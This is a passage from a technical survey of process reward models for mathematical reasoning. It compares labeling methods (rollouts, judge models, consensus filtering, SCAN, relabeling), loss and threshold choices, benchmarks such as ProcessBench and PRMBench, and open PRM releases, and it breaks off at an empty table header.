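In both discarded solutions the judge was right, so the filter throws away good labels along with bad ones.

Zhang and colleagues applied the filter to their 860,000 solutions and kept about 40% of them. On ProcessBench, the PRM trained on this filtered set clearly beat the one trained on all the rollout labels and roughly matched the one trained on the judge's labels for all 860,000 solutions. Best-of-8 scores barely differed among the three PRMs.

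Filtering reduces the amount of training data needed but not the amount of labeling, because every solution needs both rollouts and a judge's verdict before the filter can run. Based on this experiment alone, a team could have skipped the rollouts, trained on the judge's labels, and got a PRM that performed about as well.

The evidence for the filter is stronger at a larger scale. The team later filtered 3 million solutions down to 1.5 million, and its released 7-billion-parameter PRM reached an F1 of 73.5, compared with 61.2 for the judge. Rollouts probably contributed to that gain, but the paper doesn't report results for a PRM trained only on the judge's labels at this scale.

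### What the filter loses and what it lets through

Many of the discarded solutions probably contain mistakes that a completer can repair or that don't change the answer, so they aren't a random sample. When the judge detects a flaw in a solution that reaches the right answer, the rollout labels usually differ from the judge's, and the filter removes the solution. A solution whose flaw the judge misses passes both labelers and enters the training set as an example of sound reasoning.

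Zhang and colleagues' released 7-billion-parameter PRM was better at finding these flaws than one would expect from its training data. It located 53.9% of the errors in ProcessBench solutions with right answers, compared with 38.2% for their PRM trained on human labels. Presumably it learned to recognize the same kinds of mistakes from solutions in which they led to a wrong answer.

Errors that both labelers make are harder to filter out. Suppose that rollouts place the first error correctly in 50% of solutions and the judge does so in 60%, roughly matching their results on ProcessBench. If their mistakes are independent, both are right in 30% of solutions and both are wrong in 20%. If they give the same verdict in a fifth of the cases where both are wrong, the filter keeps 34% of all solutions, and 88% of those have correct labels. If they do so in half of those cases, the filter keeps 40%,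 but only 75% of those have correct labels. A high survival rate can therefore be a sign of shared errors.

Language models do share errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates how strongly the mistakes of different judge models depend on each other, with 0 meaning independent mistakes. The average dependence was 0.34 in the half of the data where the judges agreed most, higher than in the data as a whole, so selecting for agreement did not select for independent evidence.

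Using labelers from different model families should help catch labeling mistakes. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) trained a policy on its own solutions, keeping only those whose answers matched a consensus. Accuracy on 500 MATH problems rose by 4.5 percentage points when other models supplied the consensus, compared with 1.5 points when the policy's own majority answer was used and 5.5 points when known answers were used. That experiment concerns final answers, but the same reasoning applies to step labels. Zhang and colleagues used Qwen2.5 models as both completers and judge, so their filter may have let through mistakes that a model from another family would have caught.

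A team can also score how much labelers agree instead of discarding every step on which they disagree. *DC-W2S* (2026), a study of biological reasoning, scores each step as 1 minus the variance of its labels from several weak labelers. Four labels of 1 give a score of 1, and two 1s and two 0s give 0.75. A second score measures whether the labelers are consistent on similar steps. Training then treats reliable and unreliable labels differently.

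### The training loss

The classification loss for labels of 0 and 1 also works for soft labels. If yₜ is the label of step t and rₜ is the PRM's score, the cross-entropy loss for a solution is

L = −Σ [yₜ log rₜ + (1 − yₜ) log(1 − rₜ)]

With soft labels, yₜ is a fraction, and the loss is lowest when the score equals it.

The PRM scores each step at the step's last token. This type of language model processes text from left to right, so its internal state at that token reflects the problem and every step so far, but nothing later. Zhang and colleagues started from a mathematics model and replaced the layer that predicts the next token with two small layers that turn the internal state into a single number.

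The Math-Shepherd team kept the original prediction layer because its PRM outputs each judgment of a step as a marker token. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* describes a similar design, with a placeholder after each step and a loss that ignores the solution text. The argument for this design is that it keeps training closer to what the model originally learned to do. The Math-Shepherd team also tried OpenAI's three classes (good, neutral and bad) and found little difference from using two.

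The training loss usually sums over steps only up to and including the first error. If a 20-step solution went wrong at step 4 and every later step were also labeled 0, the solution would contribute 17 zeros, only one of which would mark where the reasoning failed. A PRM could then reduce its loss by giving low scores to late steps in general. Leaving the later steps unlabeled avoids this.

### Hard or soft labels

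Experiments comparing hard and soft labels seem to contradict each other. Math-Shepherd found no substantial difference. Luo and colleagues favored soft labels for OmegaPRM because PRMs trained on them classified 70.1% of test steps correctly, compared with 63.3% for hard labels. Zhang and colleagues found no significant difference on their 3 million unfiltered solutions, but after filtering, hard labels gave substantially better results on ProcessBench and best-of-8.

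Luo and colleagues also tried a pairwise method, which trains the PRM to prefer one of two possible next steps. If the steps have success rates p and q, the target probability of preferring the first is (1 + p − q) ÷ 2. For example, rates of 0.75 and 0.25 give a target of 0.75. This method reached 64.2%.

The OmegaPRM result is the weakest evidence of the three. The test set was small, and the paper doesn't state where the test set's step labels came from. If they came from rollouts, the test measured how well a PRM predicts a completer's success, which is what training on soft labels optimizes.

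The other results are consistent with each other because a success rate reflects both the difficulty of the problem and the correctness of the step. In the baker problem, the faulty subtraction has a hard label of 1 and a soft label of 0.25. The low soft label is the only sign of the error in the rollout data. Consensus filtering removes this solution. In the solutions that remain, the judge has accepted every step before the first error, so a soft label of 0.25 on one of those steps mostly reflects the difficulty of the problem. Training on that label teaches the PRM to give a correct step a low score.

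Zhang and colleagues give much the same explanation, but their comparison has a weakness. They trained on hard labels with cross-entropy and on soft labels with squared error, so the loss changed along with the labels.

*MM-PRM* (2025), which deals with problems that include images, defends soft labels by arguing that a sound step in a visually complex problem may have a low success rate, and a threshold could wrongly mark it as a mistake. This is a good argument against a high threshold. But a soft label also gives the sound step a low target, so this isn't a reason to prefer soft labels if the PRM is supposed to judge correctness.

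*From Static to Dynamic* argues that labels near 0.5 have little influence on training. This is true only when the PRM's score is also near 0.5. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the logit is r − y, where r is the PRM's score and y is the label. With a label of 0.5, the gradient is zero at a score of 0.5 but 0.45 at a score of 0.95, so the label moves a confident and possibly correct score back toward 0.5.

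A reward model can learn both step correctness and value. *Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals* (2025) trains a model with a separate output for each. The correctness output learns from the verdicts of a judge, DeepSeek-V3, and the value output learns from rollouts, so neither signal is treated as a noisy version of the other.

### Absolute and relative thresholds

Hard labels still require choosing how many successes a step needs to be accepted. Zhang and colleagues' threshold experiment, which used unfiltered solutions, favored accepting a step after a single success.

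*Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* identifies a drawback of that rule. It treats wrong labels as random flips and finds that they account for a larger share of each training update as they become more common. Steps accepted on a very low success rate behave much like flipped labels. The two findings can both be true, because a higher threshold rejects some mistakes that later steps repaired but also rejects sound steps on hard problems.

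Sun and colleagues designed EpicPRM to tell these cases apart by dividing the success rate after a step by the success rate from the bare question. Suppose a completer solves a hard problem in one of eight attempts, and a sound step leaves that rate unchanged. The ratio is 1, which is above the threshold of 0.5, so the step passes. On an easy problem that the completer solves seven times in eight, a step that lowers the rate to two in eight has a ratio of 0.29 and fails. A fixed threshold of 0.2 on the success rate after the step would wrongly reject the first step and accept the second.

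The team chose the threshold using 1,000 human-labeled steps from PRM800K. Any ratio between 0 and 1 separated correct from incorrect steps better than the single-success rule did, and the team settled on 0.5 after checking random samples. They didn't test how the threshold affects the finished PRM, because of the expense.

EpicPRM weights rollouts by log-perplexity instead of simply counting successes. For each of two completers, it divides the summed log-perplexity of the successful rollouts by the sum for all rollouts, then averages the two results. Log-perplexity is the average negative log-probability per token, so it is higher for less probable text. The published formula therefore gives more weight to improbable rollouts, although the stated aim was to reflect how probable each one is. If the rollouts have similar perplexities, the result is close to the ordinary fraction of successful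 rollouts.

The resulting dataset, Epic50k, has 50,000 step labels, about half of them negative. Sun and colleagues trained the same 1.5-billion-parameter model separately on three datasets. Its F1 on ProcessBench was 35.5 when trained on Epic50k, 26.6 when trained on the much larger Math-Shepherd dataset and 41.1 when trained on PRM800K. The new threshold may explain part of the gain over Math-Shepherd, but the two datasets also differ in their solutions, completers and balance of labels.

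### SCAN's self-denoising

Ding and colleagues' method, SCAN, cleans rollout labels without a judge. The team samples 64 or 128 solutions per question and uses only questions with high self-confidence (the model's success rate on the question). For these questions, they add solutions with right answers to the training set with every step marked correct, and run rollouts only on solutions with wrong answers.

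The labels for a wrong-answer solution are hard at first and become soft close to the error. If c is a step's success rate and S is the self-confidence, then

label = min(c ÷ S, 1) from two steps before the first failed step onward

label = 1 for earlier steps

Dividing by S corrects for the ability of the completer, much as EpicPRM's ratio does. The soft labels allow for the tendency of rollouts to place the error slightly too late. In this invented example, S is 0.8 and the real mistake is at step 4:

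| Step | Successful rollouts | Hard label | SCAN label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 of 8 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 6 of 8 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 6 of 8 | 1 | 0.94 |
| 4 | 2 of 8 | 1 | 0.31 |
| 5 | 0 of 8 | 0 | 0 |

Ding and colleagues found that a window of two steps worked well. A window of zero steps, which would reproduce hard labels, added noise, and so did a window covering the whole solution, which would make every label soft.

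On ProcessBench solutions, SCAN reduced the share of wrong labels from 51.8% to 29.4% with Qwen2.5-Math-7B as the completer, and from 56.2% to 19.1% with Llama-3.1-8B. A PRM trained on 101,000 solutions, all written and labeled by a 1.5-billion-parameter model, had an F1 of 56.8, about the same as the 56.5 from training on human labels. Adding 97,000 solutions from two other models raised the F1 to 59.1.

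These averages hide a large difference on hard problems. The 59.1 model passed only 47.8% of the sound OlympiadBench solutions, while the PRM trained on human labels passed 87.3%. SCAN also can't detect flawed solutions that reach the right answer, because it marks every solution with a right answer correct without checking it.

### Relabeling with the PRM's own scores

In *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, published in January 2026, the researchers trained a PRM on rollout labels that a 7-billion-parameter judge had corrected for repairs, and then let it revise them:

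1. The PRM scores every step in its own training data.
2. If the score r differs from the current label y by more than a threshold δ, r replaces y. Otherwise the label stays.
3. The team trains the PRM again on the revised labels and repeats the process with a smaller δ.

The threshold δ starts at 0.3, then drops to 0.2 and 0.1. A step labeled 0 with a score of 0.85 gets the new label 0.85 in the first round. A step labeled 1 with a score of 0.8 keeps its label at first, but the label can change once δ is 0.1.

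This can work because a PRM trains on similar steps from many solutions, so one unlucky set of rollouts needn't determine its score. But it can also confirm the PRM's own mistakes. The paper justifies the procedure by saying that little noise remains after the judge's corrections, so when the PRM's score strongly disagrees with a label, the label is more likely to be wrong. Yet with the same completer and judge, only 69.3% of the corrected labels matched human labels in a PRM800K sample. The improved results are therefore better support for the method than this justification.

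| Training labels | Solutions | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues: rollouts with a judge filter | 100,000 | 52.5 |
| Ding and colleagues: SCAN | 101,000 | 56.8 |
| Ding and colleagues: SCAN with a judge filter | 100,000 | 60.8 |
| *Noise-aware Learning*: rollouts | 128,000 | 30.4 |
| *Noise-aware Learning*: with repairs discounted | 128,000 | 44.3 |
| *Noise-aware Learning*: with relabeling as well | 128,000 | 57.4 |

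(The separate accuracies published for the PRM with repairs discounted imply an F1 of about 47, so relabeling may have added slightly less than the table suggests.)

The score for the false claim that 481 is prime fell from 88.9 to 42.6 once the team discounted repairs, and to 35.8 after relabeling. The gains in choosing solutions were smaller. The final PRM averaged 75.9% on four test sets when choosing among eight solutions per problem from a 14-billion-parameter policy, compared with 75.8% for majority voting.

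Ding and colleagues' results suggest that cleaning the rollout labels is worth doing even when a strong judge is available. Their filter used QwQ-32B, and adding SCAN raised F1 by 8.3 points.

### An order of choices

For a team building a PRM for mathematics, the evidence suggests this order:

1. Decide what the score should mean. To predict a particular policy's chance of success, use that policy's rollouts and soft labels. The remaining choices assume that the PRM should judge correctness.
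2. Select the questions before paying for labels. Remove those with doubtful answers and those that the completer almost never solves. Sampling complete solutions is enough to find the latter, and the same solutions can serve as training data.
3. If a strong judge is available, test its labels alone on a small set with human labels. Add rollouts and consensus filtering if they improve the result, preferably with a completer from a different model family.
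4. Train on hard labels after filtering, accept a step after one successful rollout, and stop at the first error.
5. Without a strong judge, adjust the success rates for the difficulty of the question and use soft labels just before the first failed step, as SCAN does. A small judge can still help by discounting repaired rollouts.
6. Have people read a sample of the right-answer solutions that passed every check, especially on the hardest problems, where neither rollouts nor agreement gives much protection against a shared mistake.

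## Testing a process reward model

Researchers test PRMs mainly with best-of-N, which checks only the final answer of the solution the PRM picks, and ProcessBench, which checks whether the PRM finds the first wrong step. A PRM can do well on one and badly on the other.

The gain a PRM shows in a best-of-N test also depends on the baseline. Sampling many solutions raises accuracy even without a PRM, because a program can take the most common answer. A fair test therefore measures how much the PRM improves on majority voting, rather than on a single solution.

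### Gains over majority voting

Math-Shepherd had three models write 256 solutions to each problem and scored each solution by its lowest-scoring step. It also tried weighting each solution's vote by its score. Suppose three solutions answer 12 and score 0.6, 0.5 and 0.5, while a fourth answers 15 and scores 0.9. Best-of-N picks 15 because that solution has the highest score, but the weighted vote picks 12, by 1.6 to 0.9.

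The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

| Policy | Test set | Majority voting | ORM | PRM | Vote weighted by ORM | Vote weighted by PRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-70B | GSM8K | 88.0 | 91.8 | 93.2 | 92.0 | 92.4 |
| LLemma-34B | GSM8K | 82.6 | 90.0 | 90.9 | 89.6 | 89.7 |
| DeepSeek-67B | GSM8K | 88.2 | 92.6 | 93.3 | 92.4 | 92.5 |
| LLaMA2-70B | MATH | 39.4 | 40.4 | 44.5 | 42.0 | 45.2 |
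| LLemma-34B | MATH | 44.2 | 43.7 | 46.0 | 45.4 | 47.3 |
| DeepSeek-67B | MATH | 45.4 | 45.3 | 47.0 | 47.0 | 48.1 |

The PRM beat majority voting in every comparison. On GSM8K, the ORM achieved most of that gain without step labels. On MATH, the ORM was about level with voting, while the PRM beat voting by 1.6 to 5.1 points.

In OmegaPRM, the PRM's apparent benefit depends heavily on the baseline. Gemini Pro solved about 51% of MATH problems with one solution each. With 64 solutions each, it solved 67.2% by plain majority vote and 69.4% when the PRM weighted the vote. The PRM therefore contributed 2.2 points of the 18.4-point gain, or 11 of the 500 test problems. In the same test, a PRM trained on PRM800K added 0.4 points to plain voting, and one trained on the Math-Shepherd data added nothing.

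Zhang and colleagues tested their PRMs on eight solutions per problem from a stronger 7-billion-parameter policy. Majority voting averaged 66.2% over seven test sets. Their first PRMs, trained on rollout labels, did worse, at 65.5% with hard labels and 64.4% with soft ones. The 7-billion-parameter PRM trained on consensus-filtered data averaged 67.6% and beat voting on all seven sets. A perfect selector would have scored 74.7%, so this PRM closed about a sixth of the gap between voting and perfect selection. The 72-billion-parameter version scored 69.3%, barely more than an ORM of the same size (68.9%).

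The smaller PRM's advantage disappeared in two other settings. When a 72-billion-parameter policy wrote the solutions, voting scored 70.2% and the PRM 69.9%. When the smaller policy wrote 64 solutions per problem for a partly different group of test sets, voting scored 56.3% and the PRM 56.1%. The second average includes a gain of 3.6 points on 500 MATH problems and a loss of 10 points on a set of only 40 contest problems.

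A judge model can also choose the best solution. Zhang and colleagues had QwQ-32B-Preview compare the eight solutions in a knockout tournament, and it matched the filtered 7-billion-parameter PRM at 67.6%. When the same judge marked each step separately and the team took the solution with the highest share of correct steps, the score was 65.3%.

PRMs can lose to majority voting partly because best-of-N picks the solution with the highest score, so one badly overrated solution is enough to spoil the result. Majority voting doesn't have this weakness. If each wrong solution has an independent 1% chance of outscoring every correct one, best-of-N has a 4% chance of picking a wrong solution when there are four of them and a 28% chance when there are 32.

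Weighted voting reduces the damage. Ding and colleagues found that it worked better than picking the solution with the highest minimum score. Another remedy, proposed in *Majority of the Bests* (Rakhsha, Madan and colleagues, 2025), is to repeatedly resample the scored solutions, note which answer best-of-N would pick each time, and return the answer picked most often. This improved on best-of-N in 25 of 30 setups.

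### Combining the step scores

The right way to combine a solution's step scores into one score depends on what the step scores estimate. The product and the minimum, which Lightman and colleagues compared, suit scores that estimate whether each step is correct.

When a PRM is trained on rollout labels, each step's score estimates the chance that the final answer will be right, so multiplying the scores counts the same uncertainty several times. Zhang and colleagues recommend using only the last score because it is based on the whole solution.

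In this invented example, solution A is sound but takes a difficult route. Solution B has a mistake in step 2 that a completer could often repair, but its later steps rely on the mistake and lead to the wrong answer.

| PRM's training labels | Solution | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Product | Minimum | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts | A (right) | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.17 | 0.30 | **0.95** |
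| Rollouts | B (wrong) | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.40 | **0.20** | **0.40** | 0.40 |
| Human | A (right) | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.95 | **0.81** | **0.90** | 0.95 |
| Human | B (wrong) | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.97 | 0.18 | 0.20 | **0.97** |

Bold marks the solution that each rule selects. With the rollout-trained PRM, only the last score selects A. The product and the minimum rank A lower because of its low first score, which reflects how much work remained rather than a mistake. With the PRM trained on human labels, the last score selects B, because its final step follows correctly from an earlier faulty step. The product and the minimum select A because they take the faulty step's low score into account.

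Real PRMs follow this pattern only loosely. The next table gives Zhang and colleagues' average best-of-8 accuracy, in percent, under each rule.

| PRM | Labels | Last | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen team's PRM on Math-Shepherd data | Rollouts | 65.4 | 64.3 | 64.9 |
| Math-Shepherd's own PRM | Rollouts | 64.1 | 64.2 | 64.5 |
| RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B | Rollouts | 63.1 | 64.9 | 63.5 |
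| Qwen team's PRM on PRM800K | Human | 64.7 | 64.9 | 65.6 |
| Qwen team's filtered 7B PRM | Rollouts and judge | 66.1 | 67.6 | 67.1 |

The last score was best for only one of the three PRMs trained purely on rollout labels. The choice of rule can also change which PRM looks better. With the product, the PRM trained on PRM800K beat the one trained on Math-Shepherd data, but with the last score it lost. A team comparing PRMs should use problems outside the test set to choose a rule for each one before running the test.

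### When the final step decides

Zhang and colleagues also checked which step received the lowest score. It was the final step in more than 40% of responses for Math-Shepherd's PRM, Skywork-PRM-7B and two versions of EurusPRM, but much less often for the Qwen team's own released PRMs. If the position were random, the final step of an eight-step solution would score lowest 12.5% of the time.

The final step usually states the answer, and the lowest score has the most influence on both the product and the minimum. In these responses, the PRM's score for the answer largely determined the score for the whole solution, much as it would with an ORM. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the practice of developing PRMs for best-of-N, which favors models that recognize correct answers, whether or not they can find mistakes.

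This is suggestive, but a low final score doesn't prove that a PRM missed an earlier error. The chance of recovering from a mistake tends to shrink with every step that builds on it, so a good estimate of value should often be lowest at the end. EurusPRM is also an implicit PRM, which learns from final answers, so we should expect it to resemble an ORM somewhat.

An ORM can also act like a PRM. When the Qwen team gave its 72-billion-parameter ORM each solution one step at a time, the ORM scored 38.9 on ProcessBench, compared with 31.5 for Math-Shepherd's PRM.

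### Why the two tests can rank PRMs in opposite order

Right answers with flawed reasoning help explain why the Qwen team's PRMs trained on rollout labels and on human labels ranked in opposite order on the two tests. Suppose a policy writes eight solutions to an Olympiad problem. Two reach the right answer, both through an invalid step, and the other six are wrong. A PRM that scores steps accurately gives all eight a low score and may pick a wrong answer. A PRM that merely recognizes a plausible answer picks one of the two solutions with the right answer and gets full credit. On ProcessBench, the first PRM would get credit for locating the invalid step, and the second would lose credit for missing it.

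The tests also use the scores differently. Best-of-N compares solutions to the same problem, so only their order matters. If a PRM halves every step score because a problem is hard, the solution with the highest minimum step score still ranks first. ProcessBench compares each score with a fixed threshold, often 0.5, so halving a sound step's score from 0.8 to 0.4 makes the step count as an error. Rollout labels cause this kind of shift because they also reflect the problem's difficulty.

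The threshold therefore affects the result. For PRMs that don't give a correct-or-incorrect prediction, Zheng and colleagues chose the threshold with the highest F1 on the GSM8K part of ProcessBench and used it for the harder parts too. A threshold that suits grade-school problems may be too strict for Olympiad problems.

Training on step labels still seems to matter for ProcessBench. In *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (September 2026), a new PRM beat Qwen2.5-Math-PRM on the MATH part, but Qwen2.5-Math-PRM did best overall, which the paper attributes to that model's additional large-scale step labels.

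### PRMBench and its nine kinds of error

ProcessBench doesn't distinguish a slip in arithmetic from a missing assumption. To test different errors separately, Song, Su and colleagues (2025), in *PRMBench*, took fully correct solutions from PRM800K and had GPT-4o rewrite them with specific flaws. The benchmark has 6,216 cases and 83,456 step labels, in three groups:

- Simplicity covers redundant steps and circular reasoning.
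- Soundness covers false statements, contradictions between steps, rules borrowed from a setting where they don't apply, and false claims made with great confidence.
- Sensitivity covers missing conditions and subtly altered statements. It also includes correct alternative solutions, which a PRM should accept.

The main score combines two F1 scores, one for detecting wrong steps and one for recognizing correct ones. People scored 83.8, and random guessing scored 50. The best models tested, Gemini 2.0 Thinking and o1-mini, both from 2024, scored 68.8. Qwen's 72-billion-parameter PRM scored 68.2, and Math-Shepherd's PRM scored 47.0.

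Some PRMs accepted most steps, whether right or wrong. ReasonEval-7B, for example, accepted 95.5% of the correct steps but caught only 21.2% of the wrong ones. PRMs also tended to miss errors near the beginning of a solution more than later ones, a pattern that Song and colleagues didn't see in the proprietary models.

Redundant steps were especially hard for PRMs to detect. Qwen's 7-billion-parameter PRM averaged 71.0 on soundness but 52.1 on simplicity. The lower simplicity score isn't necessarily a defect, because a redundant step can be correct. Zheng and colleagues, for instance, trained a PRM on PRM800K and counted the dataset's neutral steps, which are correct but make no progress, as positive examples. A PRM trained this way learns to accept steps that PRMBench labels as errors.

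Song and colleagues also compared seven PRMs' scores on PRMBench and best-of-8 and found almost no correlation (−0.05, where 1 would be perfect agreement). Math-Shepherd's PRM had the lowest PRMBench score of the seven but beat Qwen's 7-billion-parameter PRM at best-of-8, by 74.3% to 73.4%. This result fits the Qwen team's finding. However, seven models give only 21 pairs to rank, and their best-of-8 scores all fell within 2.4 points of each other, so small random differences could have caused much of the mismatch between the two rankings.

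PRMBench has two weaknesses. First, the errors that GPT-4o inserts on request may differ from the mistakes models make when solving problems, the kind ProcessBench uses. People checked only a tenth of the cases and approved over 92% of the changes they saw. Second, the solutions come from PRM800K, a common training set, so *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) excludes all models trained on it from its PRMBench results.

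### Newer tests

*Socratic-PRMBench* (2025) is a step-level benchmark that sorts its cases by reasoning pattern instead of error type. VisualProcessBench uses questions with images and requires the model to judge every step. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* gives each model its own threshold on VisualProcessBench, the one that maximizes overall F1. A fixed threshold of 0.5 would penalize a PRM more for scores that are consistently too high or too low.

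*AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models judge steps taken by AI agents that search the web, run commands or serve customers. Human experts labeled 8,509 steps in 1,000 task attempts as helpful, neutral or harmful. Twenty general-purpose models served as judges. The best, Gemini 3 Flash Preview in its reasoning mode, labeled 81.6% of the steps correctly but found the first error, or recognized that there was none, in only 65.8% of the attempts. Neutral steps, such as a reasonable search that finds nothing, were particularly hard to judge because their value often becomes clear only later.

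Unlike on PRMBench, judges that labeled steps more accurately here were also better at telling whether an attempt had succeeded (a correlation of 0.81). These judges ranged from small open models to leading commercial ones, so general ability probably explains both results.

Fan and colleagues also ran a best-of-8 test on GAIA, a set of research tasks for agents, where majority voting scored 49.1%. With DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking as the judge, picking an attempt by its predicted outcome scored 56.6%. Using the step labels to choose among the attempts that the judge predicted would succeed raised this to 64.2%. The percentages are consistent with a set of 53 tasks, so the step labels added about four correct tasks. Two of the five judges did no better than majority voting even with the step labels.

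The older benchmarks are still in use. *GPRM* (November 2026) reports results on ProcessBench and PRMBench, and also on Agent Error Bench, which requires a model to find the earliest critical mistake in an agent's work.

### Agreement among different models

Majority voting fails when one model keeps making the same mistake. In July 2026, *LLMs as a Jury* reported that agreement among different models can fix this and select answers better than PRMs do. Qwen3-235B wrote 12 solutions to each problem. A panel of Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5 then each solved the problem once, independently, and the panel's most common answer decided which of the 12 solutions to pick. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

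| Selector | MATH (500 problems) | AIME 2024 (30) | AIME 2025 (30) | GPQA, graduate science (198) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote over the 12 solutions | 95.2 | 36.7 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 92.8 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 29.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 94.6 | 50.0 | 33.3 | 32.3 |
| ThinkPRM-14B | 93.6 | 33.3 | 36.7 | 26.8 |
| AceMath-72B-RM (an ORM) | 95.6 | 56.7 | 36.7 | 30.3 |
| Panel of four models | 96.6 | 56.7 | 40.0 | 35.9 |
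| Perfect selector | 98.6 | 56.7 | 43.3 | 53.0 |

All three PRMs did worse than ordinary majority voting on MATH and GPQA. The panel's lead over the PRMs on MATH is statistically significant, but its one-point lead over the ORM and its lead over the larger Qwen PRM on GPQA are not. Each problem in the AIME sets is worth 3.3 points.

The comparison is fair for choosing between methods in practice, but it doesn't isolate how well PRMs judge solutions. A PRM only scores what Qwen3-235B wrote, whereas the panel adds new attempts by three other strong models. If one of them is much better than the rest, its answer alone might do as well as the panel's. According to the paper, the panel doesn't beat its strongest member when abilities are very unequal, but users rarely know in advance which member that is.

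The method works to the extent that models make different mistakes. The measured correlation between errors was 0.68 for repeated samples from one model and 0.47 for models from different families, so even the panel's errors were far from independent. Under the paper's statistical model, four models that are each right 70% of the time would all be wrong on 0.8% of problems if their errors were independent, and on 11% if the correlation were 0.47.

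A wrong consensus is hardest to detect when the models also give the same wrong answer. All four did so on 0.4% of the MATH problems, 3% of the GPQA questions and 14% of the questions in MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test where models can easily choose the same wrong option.

The panel needs four full solutions per problem, while a PRM only has to score solutions that already exist. Querying two models first, and the others only if those two disagree, reduces the average to 2.2 solutions per problem on MATH. A panel that compares final answers can't locate a mistake, so it can replace a PRM for choosing answers but not for scoring steps.

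## Open models and datasets

Teams that need step scores can download a trained PRM instead of building their own. Most open PRMs have 7 or 8 billion parameters and specialize in mathematics. They differ mainly in the source of their labels, which affects how well they find mistakes.

### The main releases

Some of the oldest open PRMs are the one from Math-Shepherd and two from the open-source project RLHFlow. According to Zhang and colleagues, both RLHFlow models started from Llama 3.1, and the "Mistral" and "Deepseek" in their names refer to the models that wrote the training solutions. Skywork, a team at the Chinese company Kunlun, released two PRMs in November 2024.

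Newer releases take their labels from more varied sources. Kamoi and colleagues (2026) used Z3 and Isabelle, two programs that check logic and proofs, to produce the labels for *Qwen 2.5 7B FoVer PRM 2026*. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* generates step labels from planning problems. Hugging Face's *Qwen2.5 Math 7B SHARP Step* describes a PRM trained on solutions with hallucinated passages marked, and its *Qwen-VL-PRM-7B* describes one for problems with images.

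| Model | Source of labels | Training examples | Base model | License | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | Rollouts | 440,000 | Mistral 7B | – | Comparison with earlier research |
| RLHFlow-PRM-Mistral-8B and -Deepseek-8B | Rollouts | 273,000 and 253,000 | Llama 3.1 8B | – | Comparison with earlier research |
| Skywork-PRM-1.5B and -7B | – | – | Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct, same sizes | Skywork Community License | Choosing answers with little computing power |
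| EurusPRM-Stage1 and -Stage2 | Final answers only | 463,000 (Stage1) | A 7B model | – | Research on implicit PRMs |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B and -72B | Rollouts and a judge, where they agree | 1.5 million | Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct, same sizes | Qwen license (7B) | Finding mistakes in mathematics |
| Universal-PRM-7B | Rollouts and a judge | 690,000 | A 7B model | – | Finding mistakes in mathematics |
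| SCAN-Pro-7B | Cleaned rollouts | 197,000 | Qwen2.5-Math 7B | – | Research on labeling without a judge |
| Qwen2.5-PRM-7B-PDDL | Planning problems | – | Qwen2.5 7B | – | Mathematics mixed with other reasoning |
| FoVer PRM (2026) | Formal verification | – | Qwen2.5 7B | Apache 2.0 | Logic and theorem proving |
| Qwen-VL-PRM-7B | – | 300,000 | Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct | Apache 2.0 | Problems with images |
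| SHARP Step | Marked hallucinations | – | Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | Apache 2.0 | Unsupported claims in mathematics |

Apache 2.0 allows commercial use, as does Skywork's license, subject to its own conditions. Where the license column has a dash, it is best to check the terms with the developers first.

Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B is a sensible first choice for mathematics. Ding and colleagues had several PRMs choose from the same eight solutions per problem. The Qwen model averaged 70.1%, Universal-PRM 69.8%, and the two RLHFlow models 69.0% and 68.7%. Majority voting averaged 68.7%.

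Skywork ran a similar test with 64 solutions per problem and three policies. Its 7-billion-parameter PRM beat majority voting by 1.4 to 5.1 percentage points, with the largest gain for the weakest policy. RLHFlow's Deepseek model did worse than majority voting with all three policies. A 72-billion-parameter ORM from Qwen was the best selector for every policy, so a team that only wants right answers and can run a large model may not need a PRM.

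### Datasets for training a PRM

PRM800K is still the natural first choice for training a PRM to find mistakes, although it covers only MATH problems. Math-Shepherd's data is more useful for training one to predict whether a solution will succeed. Epic50k is much smaller, so training on it takes less compute.

VL-PRM300K has about 300,000 examples for problems with images, mostly of abstract and elementary reasoning. The SHARP corpus has reasoning with hallucinations marked, and its CC BY 4.0 license allows reuse with credit.

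### ProcessBench scores in January 2025

Zhang and colleagues compared open PRMs with general models prompted to find the first error. The two halves of each row are unrelated.

| Trained PRM | F1 | Prompted general model | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B | 26.6 | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 58.0 |
| RLHFlow-PRM-Mistral-8B | 28.4 | Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 61.2 |
| EurusPRM-Stage2 | 31.3 | GPT-4o | 61.9 |
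| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | 31.5 | QwQ-32B-Preview | 71.5 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 42.1 | o1-mini | 87.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 73.5 | | |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 78.3 | | |

The 7-billion-parameter Qwen PRM beat every open general-purpose model in the comparison, including models ten times its size. Only o1-mini was clearly better than the Qwen PRMs.

### ProcessBench scores since then

*LSR-Ben* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 open PRMs and 11 general models. It tested seven of the general models with and without "thinking", a mode in which the model reasons at length before it answers. The next table combines these results with scores from *GPRM* and the GenPRM study.

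| Trained PRM | F1 | Prompted general model | F1 without thinking | F1 with thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
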